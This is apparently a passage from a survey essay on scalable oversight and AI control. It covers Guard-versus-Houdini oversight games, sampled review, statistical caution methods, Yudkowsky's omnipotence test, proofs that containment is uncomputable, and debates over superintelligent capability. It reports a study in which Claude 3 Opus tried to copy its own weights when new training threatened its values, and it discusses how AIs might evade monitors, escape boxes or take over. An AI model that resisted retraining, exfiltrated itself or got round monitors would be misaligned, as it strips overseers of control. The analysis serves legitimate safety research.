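Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and an AI trying to defeat it, the Houdini. They gave each model two ratings for each game, one for its skill in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

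p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a rating 400 points lower gives it about 9%.

They then compared skill at each game with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. They expected skill to stay flat until a model was able enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and finally level off. Two superintelligences playing noughts and crosses would always draw, for example, because extra intelligence doesn't help once both sides play perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

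The main experiments used four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly eliminating them | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
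| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden malicious change to a program | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, so oversight by debate is barely better than guessing at this gap. In the other games, random play would almost never win. Wargames has the lowest success rate even though greater ability helped only the Guards, so a favourable trend isn't enough if the overseer starts too far behind.

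In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced working backdoors more often, but the working ones were no harder to detect. This is mildly reassuring, although the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

### How long a chain should be

The table already gives the success rates for the best number of steps in each game. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so a longer chain has more chances to fail.

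As a made-up example of the tradeoff, suppose the final AI is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that a Guard is 600 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability. Oversight would then succeed 24% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 68% with four, but only 61% with ten.

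If the game gave overseers no advantage at equal ability, a single step would succeed only 1% of the time, and Engels and colleagues prove that a longer chain would do even worse. A chain can therefore help only if overseers already have such an advantage. This is a more exact version of the requirement that checking be easier than doing.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each attempt had a 10% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control and developers made one attempt a year, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after about six and a half years. Developers could lower the risk by making fewer attempts or by making each one safer.

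### What the games leave out

Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to get the 400-point estimates, because the ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. They also assumed that skill would not level off. The most capable model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and nobody knows how many points would separate it from a superintelligence, or whether votes on chatbot answers could measure the difference.

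The models were also playing roles. Engels and colleagues instructed them to deceive, and deception on instruction may not resemble deception by an AI that has its own reasons to deceive. In Wargames, a third model acted as narrator and decided whether the escape had succeeded, so a plan only had to sound convincing to that model. The debates depended on the two debaters opposing each other, but advanced AIs might cooperate to mislead the judge.

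The most important omission is a test of the whole chain. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results, as if success at one step had no effect on the next. In a real chain, each AI would have to become trustworthy enough to oversee its successor. Catching a model inserting a backdoor doesn't make the model trustworthy, and an error at one step could carry over to all the later ones. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but the method does show developers that they should measure how much of an advantage overseers have at equal ability and whether it grows or shrinks as models improve.

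### Scarce and slow checks

Even a capable and trustworthy overseer may have too little time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor can't review every decision of a fleet of agents that never stop working. The supervisor has to choose which agents to examine, and needs clear rules for when an agent must pause and ask for human input.

Reviewing a random sample of actions lets supervisors measure common faults, but they can't rely on it to prevent rare ones. Suppose a fleet of AIs takes 500,000 actions a day and its supervisors can review 1,000 of them. If 1% of all actions contain a certain fault, a random sample will include about ten examples a day. But a single disastrous action has a 99.8% chance of going unreviewed.

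A review can also be too slow to block an action before it takes effect, although developers can still use the verdict in training. Overseers who are slower than the AI can therefore shape its later behaviour more easily than they can stop it in an emergency.

Carlsmith considers both problems less fundamental than the problem of recognising superhuman strategies. Trusted AI reviewers would be cheaper and faster than people, so the main question would be whether companies paid for enough computing. They might not, because a company that thoroughly monitored everything its AI did could fall behind its competitors.

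### Practice in 2026

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, though some may do so privately. Simpler forms of AI review are in use. The paper cites a description of Anthropic's development process in which automatic reviews check the work and people deal only with exceptions.

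Researchers originally worried that AI would produce work too difficult for people to understand. Bodkin and colleagues think that, long before then, AI could produce more work than people can oversee. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

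In randomised experiments, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors than those who learned without AI. Scalable oversight requires people to get better at overseeing AI as it becomes more capable, but if this result is typical, they may get worse at it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood the work well enough, the team would have to stop until somebody did. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions. The audits would reveal when people no longer understood the AI's work and give the company a reason to stop, though they wouldn't help anyone understand work that was beyond human comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI companies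 that requires such evidence of understanding.

### Statistical guarantees

Another line of research aims to guarantee that violations stay below a chosen rate. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe a method that gives each action an AI might take the score

U − λΔ

Here U is how much the AI favours the action, Δ is how far the overseers' ratings of it differ from their ratings of a safe fallback, and λ is the level of caution. The system takes the action with the highest score, then adjusts λ according to the result:

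new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

In this formula, ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the target rate of violations, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, so caution keeps rising if more than one action in twenty is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate can't exceed the target, even if somebody chooses the situations to make the method fail.

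The test used 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a minimal solution, which served as the safe fallback, as well as a medium and a thorough one. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each solution after seeing only a few files from the project.

| Setting | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
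|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker overseers kept violations close to or below the target. But with a 5% target, the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than it would have solved by always using the fallback.

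The guarantee doesn't require overseers as capable as the AI. If they can hardly tell harmful actions from safe ones, λ rises until the system almost always chooses the fallback, which is safe but not very useful. Somebody still has to find out whether each action was a violation. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates random errors and limited delays in this information. The method wouldn't work if an AI caused harm that nobody ever recognised, because λ would fall after each harmful action as if it had been safe.

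The method also needs a fallback that is actually safe. It controls an average over many actions, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A company that discovered a planted security flaw could adjust λ to be more cautious, but it would have no chance to do so after a successful takeover.

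## Designing for an AI of unlimited ability

Most of the safeguards described so far stop working above some level of ability, and developers can't be sure when an AI will reach it. They could estimate the AI's abilities and leave a margin for error, or they could use worst-case analysis and judge each safeguard by the most capable and hostile AI it could face. Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *On Controllability of AI* that researchers in cryptography, risk management and computational complexity also concentrate on the worst case, because it shows the least effort a complete solution would take. He applies this to a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and reasons that people who could control it could also control any simpler AI.

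Designing for an AI of unlimited ability works for barriers, since a barrier that stops the strongest attacker will stop a weaker one. It works less well for methods that rely on the AI's own abilities. Davis's instruction about admirable people, for example, might work on a superintelligence but fail on a weaker machine that couldn't understand it. Nor does failing against the worst imaginable AI show that a safeguard is useless, since it might still hold every AI that people build for years.

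### Yudkowsky's omnipotence test

The most demanding standard of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last updated in 2016), he tells designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. If the AI would then do something terrible, he says they should treat this as a bug, because they have written a program that "in some sense 'wanted' to hurt you" and lacked only the knowledge and power to do it.

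An AI can pass the test without using its new power well. It could notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself until people have investigated.

Yudkowsky compares a design that would fail if an AI had unlimited ability to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA wouldn't ignore that fault even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. He thinks AI designers should be equally strict because they can't be very confident about how powerful an advanced AI might become or how quickly it might act, and safety shouldn't depend on their guesses. He also thinks that failing in the unlimited case exposes a more general flaw in the design.

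Yudkowsky's main example is a sudden gain in ability. Under an ordinary plan, programmers monitor the AI and press a pause button if it becomes unexpectedly powerful. This works only if they can react before the AI does anything irreversible. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect its own new abilities and pause until a programmer approves their use, so that safety doesn't depend on how fast the programmers react. OpenAI's 30-second rule for alarms, by contrast, is safe only if an agent can do little harm in 30 seconds.

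Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the AI's plans. If designers list the plans an AI must not carry out, they will leave out some that a more powerful AI could think of. He would have them list the kinds of plan it may carry out, so that new options stay off limits until somebody approves them. The robot that puts everyone into a coma to prevent harm can do so because nobody prohibited it, whereas a robot limited to approved treatments would have to ask first.

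He also counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way around its security, even if the designers fully expect it to find nothing, because they could have used the computing power for something else.

Designers can still use limits on the AI's ability as a second line of defence. They might build an AI that doesn't want to communicate with the outside world in ways they haven't approved, and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky would have them design the AI as if the cage were certain to fail, and then design the cage as if the AI's good motives had failed. They may assume only at the second stage that the AI has realistic powers and can't break the laws of physics.

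### What the test rules out

An omnipotent AI could leave any box and take any reward token, so a design that relies on boxes or reward tokens for safety fails the test. Some methods that work through an AI's motives fail too. In the earlier example of Carlsmith's scheme, an AI valued a successful takeover at 100 and continued good behaviour at 40. An omnipotent AI can't fail, so an attempt is worth the full 100 to it, however much it would dislike failure. An inhibition about deceit doesn't help either, because the AI could take over without deceiving anyone. Its designers would have to make it care less about power, object to every means of taking power, or value the alternative more.

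Applying the test doesn't require predicting that an AI will become omnipotent. Yudkowsky accepts that it may be impossible for an AI to make good use of suddenly acquired unlimited power. An engineer can likewise design a bridge to carry fully loaded lorries from end to end without expecting that traffic jam. Physical limits on a superintelligence's abilities are therefore no objection to the test, though they would be a good objection to a forecast of omnipotence.

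A more serious difficulty is that nobody can run the test. Designers have to work out from the design what the AI would do, and they can't yet do this reliably for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. Experiments on safe inputs may not show what it would do either, for the reasons Carlsmith gives. An AI that pauses itself also needs a working detector and motives that don't lead it to evade that detector. The test therefore replaces an assumption about the AI's ability with one about its design and motives. This is an improvement if designers have more influence over what an AI wants than over how powerful it becomes, which is uncertain for AIs that learn their goals in training.

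### Gaps in ability between AIs

In the comments on Arbital's copy of *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, someone whom a later comment calls only Paul raises an objection. He considers an AI made of many interacting subsystems, or a world with many AIs, and asks whether everything must stay safe even if one subsystem or AI becomes omniscient and the others don't. He agrees that this would be a good property but finds it "pretty ambitious", and he isn't convinced that it matters much. He doesn't expect massive differences in power to arise in normal operation without the AIs that design new AIs noticing.

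Paul also anticipates the objection that if a large enough gap would be disastrous, nobody should trust the real gap to be small. He doesn't find this compelling when designers can state fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

Yudkowsky, who apparently wrote the answer, argues that designers should make the system detect when one part gets too far ahead of another and then limit that part, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way. He asks Paul what mechanism would otherwise keep the system safe. The later comment suggests that this misses Paul's point, because Paul had said that a dangerous gap was unlikely, not that it would be safe.

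Engels and colleagues measured oversight using games, and their results suggest what a precise limit might look like. By their formula, an overseer needs a rating about 380 points above that of the AI it oversees to win 90% of the time. If developers can measure ratings this well, Yudkowsky's precaution is fairly easy to take, since they can have the system pause when the lead falls below 380 points. If they can't, it is hard to see why Paul is confident that a large gap would be noticed. The precaution therefore seems worthwhile in both cases, although the overseen AI might defeat it by hiding its ability.

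### Why no procedure can recognise every harmful program

Some researchers have used worst-case analysis to argue that certain kinds of control are impossible. The best-known example is a proof by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine people who have confined a superintelligence perfectly and want to know whether releasing it would be safe.

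They define a procedure, Harm(R, D), to answer this question. R is the AI's program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Harm returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. It must always finish and be right about every program and input. A second procedure would then block R if Harm returned "true" and run it otherwise.

The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a story about a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author decides to look up his own book and do the opposite of what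 the catalogue predicts, so the catalogue can't be right about his book. In the same way, a program could run a halting predictor on its own code, then loop for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stop otherwise.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect Harm procedure would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and, if T ever finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
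3. Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer is "true" if T halts and "false" if it runs for ever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that is hard to judge. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. If the conjecture is true, the program will never open the safe, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

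### What follows from the proof

Therefore, no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program a computer could run and can take at least one action that harms people. They conclude that "containment" is impossible to compute.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment unusually strictly, as a strategy that stops a superintelligence from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Keeping the computer switched off doesn't count, because that also prevents harmless actions. The paper therefore proves that a perfect filter is impossible, but not that a superintelligence could get out of a box or would do any harm.

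Alfonseca and colleagues also say that people will have to accept some error rate in judging whether machines are harmful, though it could be arbitrarily small. This applies to a checker that must always answer yes or no, since one that may also answer "don't know" could avoid errors altogether.

The proof does not depend on the AI's intelligence. HaltHarm can be a very stupid program, and ordinary programming languages can express any computation. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people can be equally relaxed about a superintelligence, because machine learning makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. This concern is reasonable, but it comes from experience with machine learning rather than from the theorem.

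The result also holds however intelligent the checker is. If a superintelligence is itself a program, it can't solve the halting problem, so even a perfectly loyal one couldn't correctly judge every other AI. This makes the result more relevant to scalable oversight than to boxing.

### Refusing programs that nobody has shown to be safe

A cautious operator doesn't need to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easier to verify.

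Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. But it warns that an AI's effects could still be hard to predict in practice.

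Researchers also disagree about whether Rice's theorem, a more general result about what procedures can determine from a program's code, applies to traits such as intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to argue that nobody could always tell whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024) finds that the theorem doesn't generally apply to such traits, but *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) still relies on it. The proof about harm doesn't need Rice's theorem, because it relies directly on the halting problem.

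Pérez-Acle works out what a cautious gatekeeper can guarantee. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the safe programs that the gatekeeper has to admit, and A the ones it actually admits. It succeeds if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A checker can admit everything it must and nothing unsafe whenever some set A between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. A hospital that needs only a few hundred programs could use a list of them, if somebody had shown that each was safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to the core of an operating system, works on a similar principle, admitting only the extensions it can prove safe.

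The gatekeeper also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any reliable set of rules. The program searches for a proof, under those rules, that it is safe, and opens a forbidden vault if it finds one. Reliable rules can't allow such a proof, because the program would find it and open the vault. The program therefore never opens the vault, so it is safe even though the rules exclude it. It is only slightly longer than the rules.

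In tests on very small model machines, a crude rule admitted only machines that contained no forbidden action. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A cleverer rule could have accepted more of the safe machines, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

### Time limits and hostile programs

The halting problem arises only because programs may run forever. If an operator stops every program after a fixed number of steps, a checker can find out whether a program does anything forbidden by running it in isolation for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster on every program. For any faster checker, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

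Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them has an answer that a large enough computer could find. This is little help in practice, because a program with just 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker that is always right about programs of a given size needs at least roughly as much memory as they do. This is similar to Ashby's law, which Song and colleagues cite, but it applies only to checkers that are never wrong and never abstain.

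Programs that cause this kind of trouble are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while a test of 128 steps missed none.

Random programs are a poor guide to what a hostile superintelligence would write, and it could produce programs that mislead a particular test. It would gain much less against a gatekeeper that refuses any program it can't prove safe, because the gatekeeper would also refuse a program designed to be impossible to judge.

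A superintelligence would do better to exploit the definition of harm. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper checks for a specified event, such as opening a safe, and he points out that this isn't a model of harm. An AI could give false advice about a drug while performing only permitted operations. The superhuman strategies that worry Carlsmith could also consist entirely of harmless-looking steps. Even a perfect proof that the AI never did anything on the forbidden list would then give little assurance of safety.

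### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues propose building AIs that always stop. They define alignment by a judge, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. But developers could start with components they have proved always stop, and combine them only in ways that preserve this property.

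An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations on each input, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and judge each output. But even for 100-bit inputs, about the length of a twelve-letter word, testing a billion inputs a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend running the judge each time the AI is used. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a standard one that the judge accepts. This ensures that the judge accepts every output the system gives, however capable the AI is. But it is difficult to write a judge that recognises harm, and a sufficiently capable AI could look for harmful outputs that the judge accepts.

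The guarantee breaks down when developers put a model in a loop and let it keep working as an agent, because the loop may never end. One remedy is a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the AI a goal of the form

U = R − C

where R is the reward for what it achieves and C is a cost that grows with time. If no achievement is worth more than 100 and the cost starts at 1 and doubles every hour, continuing is a losing proposition after seven hours. However, this works only if the AI actually pursues U, which is the problem of shaping its motives again. A counter doesn't depend on what the AI wants, but an AI that can alter or escape from the counter could keep going.

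Melo and colleagues say that a machine that halts isn't necessarily aligned. An AI that sent one disastrous email and then stopped would meet the halting requirement. Halting only makes it possible, in principle, to determine whether a machine is aligned.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification has become much more practical since Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are reusable code that programmers build into larger programs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

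EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs will exit normally, without crashing or making a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. An input of that size has around 500 million bits, so no computer could try every possible input. The proofs cover them all, including any that a superintelligence might devise.

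Formal verification can provide guarantees that don't depend on an attacker's ability. It could make boxes stronger by removing some of the flaws through which an AI might escape. A capable AI can help with security without being trusted, because a simple program can check any formal proof it writes.

But the guarantee holds only for those test programs, and only within a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. An attacker could still exploit something the model leaves out, such as a hardware fault or a careless employee. The libraries are also much easier to reason about than an AI, because people wrote their code for known purposes and "does not crash" has an exact definition. Nobody has defined "does not harm people" as exactly, and a large neural network has no code in which its goals are written down. The result weakens the claim that verification is hopeless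 for complex software, but it is little evidence that anyone could verify a superintelligence's motives.

### Yampolskiy's case against controllability

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that control is impossible. He says that computer scientists usually try to show that a problem can be solved before they invest heavily in it, and that nobody has shown this for the control problem.

He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

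| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for orders, and stops at a gym because the passenger needs exercise |

With explicit control, people are in charge but may give the AI foolish or malicious orders. An AI with delegated control may keep people safe, but they are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety.

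The dilemma is real, but it has little to do with superintelligence. If a passenger foolishly orders a taxi driver to stop immediately, the driver will probably stop at the next safe place. Yampolskiy calls this implicit control, and most people would consider it both safe enough and under their control. His conclusion follows only if control means that the AI obeys every order and safety means that nothing can go wrong. But the compromise is harder to accept when an AI is so much more capable than people that they can't tell a wise refusal from a self-serving one.

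Yampolskiy sets a very high standard for safety. He thinks that people can at best make AI safer, and that this isn't enough, because where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". But partial safety can delay failure for a long time. In the earlier example, a 10% risk of losing control each year made failure more likely than not within seven years. With a 1% annual risk, it would take about 69 years to reach that point. Yampolskiy is right that any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to failure, so people would have to keep reducing the risk to avoid it.

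He also quotes an argument that nobody could control every AI in the world. Even if engineers built an advanced AI and proved it safe, somebody could copy the program, remove its safety features and distribute the result too widely for anyone to recall it. Even a design that passed Yudkowsky's test wouldn't prevent this. The argument assumes that outsiders can obtain and run the program, but better security and restrictions on hardware might stop them.

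### Whether lasting control requires foreseeing everything

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues that permanent control of an AI requires its makers to anticipate and pre-empt every countermeasure it might take. It concludes that they must eventually fail with a superintelligence, which is by definition faster and more intelligent than they are.

The premise is too strong as a general claim. The proofs for the 123 libraries rule out crashes from any input under 64 megabytes, even though nobody has thought of most of those inputs. People can therefore control something without foreseeing everything it might try, if they can rule out whole classes of action at once. The premise is much more plausible for a superintelligence acting in the wider world, where it would have too many options for anyone to rule them out this way.

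It also applies only to an AI that looks for countermeasures. Sekatskaya expects advanced AIs to look for them because developers shape AIs under the threat of modification or deletion, which gives any AI with goals of its own a reason to hide them. She cites 2024 experiments with Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights to another computer in 35% to 80% of the cases where it had the opportunity, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about new training that threatened its values.

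Yudkowsky and Sekatskaya agree that people shouldn't build an AI that wants to resist them and then rely on being able to stop it. Yudkowsky would instead design an AI that doesn't want to resist. Sekatskaya doubts that training can achieve this and proposes a social contract, under which people and AIs would cooperate because both benefit. But an omnipotent AI would need nothing from people and could break the contract without risk, so it would keep its side only if it already cared about people or about keeping its promises.

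## Whether superintelligence would be all-powerful

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test asks designers to imagine an all-powerful AI, not to expect one. Critics complain that other writers on AI risk do expect something close to it, and that this distorts their conclusions about control. The objection runs as follows:

1. Many analyses credit a superintelligence with whatever ability would defeat the safeguard under discussion.
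2. Intelligence does not bring unlimited power.
3. The limits are tight enough to matter for control.
4. Such analyses therefore misjudge which control methods would work.

Hardly anyone denies that a superintelligence would have limits. People mostly disagree about whether those limits would hinder it, because an AI could be far from all-powerful and still escape from a particular computer or win a particular conflict.

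### Davis's charges and MIRI's reply

In his 2014 review, Davis accuses Bostrom of treating intelligence as a single quantity with almost no upper limit. He expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thinks Bostrom's argument depends on it. Bostrom points out that the gap between a mouse and an average person is vastly larger than the gap between that person and Einstein, and infers that an AI that has crossed the large gap will soon cross the small one. Davis accepts the sizes of the gaps but argues that the small one could take longer to cross, because researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

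Davis also doubts that more intelligence must bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the world. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. By his argument, a superintelligence might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse, with greater intelligence but without the kind of power humans gained.

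Davis's most serious criticism is that Bostrom assumes a superintelligence could do practically anything. In Bostrom's account, it quickly acquires technology and powers of manipulation far beyond any that existed before, and it outwits eight billion people who do not want to be enslaved. Davis finds the same assumption in the promised benefits, which include an end to war and almost complete protection from asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics.

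The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never claimed omnipotence or infinite intelligence. Bostrom offers his equations for the growth of intelligence only as illustrations, and he remarks that nobody could infer from an IQ of 6,455 what an AI could do. According to MIRI, his argument needs only some ability that helps an AI improve itself, such as programming. The important questions are whether gains in that ability lead to faster gains, whether they also improve skills such as strategy and persuasion, and how quickly this happens. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many things humans can't do, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans.

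MIRI is right about what Bostrom claimed, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a writer can deny that an AI would be omnipotent and still assume, at each point in an argument, that it has the skill it needs. For example, Bostrom expects the AI that knows only peptide chemistry to work out the rest eventually, but he doesn't establish how much anyone could deduce from that subject alone. The complaint applies less to Carlsmith, because he states the assumption of an easy takeover and then examines what changes without it.

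### Ball's charge of hand-waving

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a more careful version of this complaint in *2023*, an essay published in 2026. He concedes that few people literally believe a superintelligence could do anything. He objects to a pattern of argument in which someone asks how an AI would accomplish a certain feat, is told that it could because it is superintelligent, and is then expected to agree that governments must ban it.

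Ball's examples come from Yudkowsky, who has claimed that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few frames of video of a falling apple. Yudkowsky has also suggested that it could design a genetic sequence that would lead to molecular nanotechnology, and use that to take over the world. Ball says he would support a ban if he believed an AI could develop such technology practically overnight. These examples show that one very influential writer makes strong assumptions about ability, but not that the case for worry depends on those assumptions.

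Unstated assumptions are common among optimists too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers also left about a third of their causal claims unstated. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts.

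The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the optimists, expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. His whole argument about persuasion also depends on an assumption about capability, namely that these assistants will be at least as smart as the attackers.

### What greater speed would bring

Davis gives little weight to speed because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. MIRI replies that saving time is what makes a fast AI worrying. Bostrom estimates that physics allows thinking at least a million times faster than the human brain's, since light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. At that speed, AI scientists with no other advantage could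 do about 115 years of human thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), a reply to Ball, starts from more modest assumptions and calculates that ten thousand copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do as much work in a day as one person could do in about 274 years.

In a conflict, Davis's argument fails because the slower side doesn't get the extra time. But progress can also depend on experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Suppose a project would take people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. Scientists who thought a million times faster would still need five years and about three minutes. If waiting took up only 1% of the ten years, they would finish in about five weeks. Ten thousand copies may also achieve less than ten thousand times as much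 as one, because some steps can't begin until others have finished.

MIRI concedes part of this in a note. If a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, having to build it could hold the AI back, and people could more easily monitor and regulate the AI's progress. MIRI advises against gambling on such obstacles. That advice is sensible for someone deciding how much to worry, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which obstacles to put in an AI's way.

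### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and list six kinds of limit. The table also gives a reason why each limit might not hold a superintelligence back very much.

| Limit | What it rules out | Why it may leave plenty of room |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, or unlimited computing in a finite space | By Bostrom's figures, the human brain is a millionfold or more short of some physical limits |
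| Real time | Learning an experiment's result early, unless a simulation is precise enough | An AI could run many experiments at once |
| Physical manipulation | Building every imaginable arrangement of matter, or building anything instantly | Existing machines may be enough for its purposes |
| Ignorance | Perfect measurement, prediction and control | Good estimates often suffice |
| Complexity | Quick exact answers to every case of certain hard problems | Approximate answers are often good enough |
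| Logic | A procedure that answers every mathematical question | Few practical tasks need one |

Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The same is true of the feats that matter most for control. The laws of physics neither rule out nor guarantee that an AI could talk a guard into opening a door or find a flaw in the software that confines it, so somebody has to study the guard and the software to find out.

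Some of the limits are also less certain than others, because much of what computer scientists believe about hard problems rests on unproved conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI models have already produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis.

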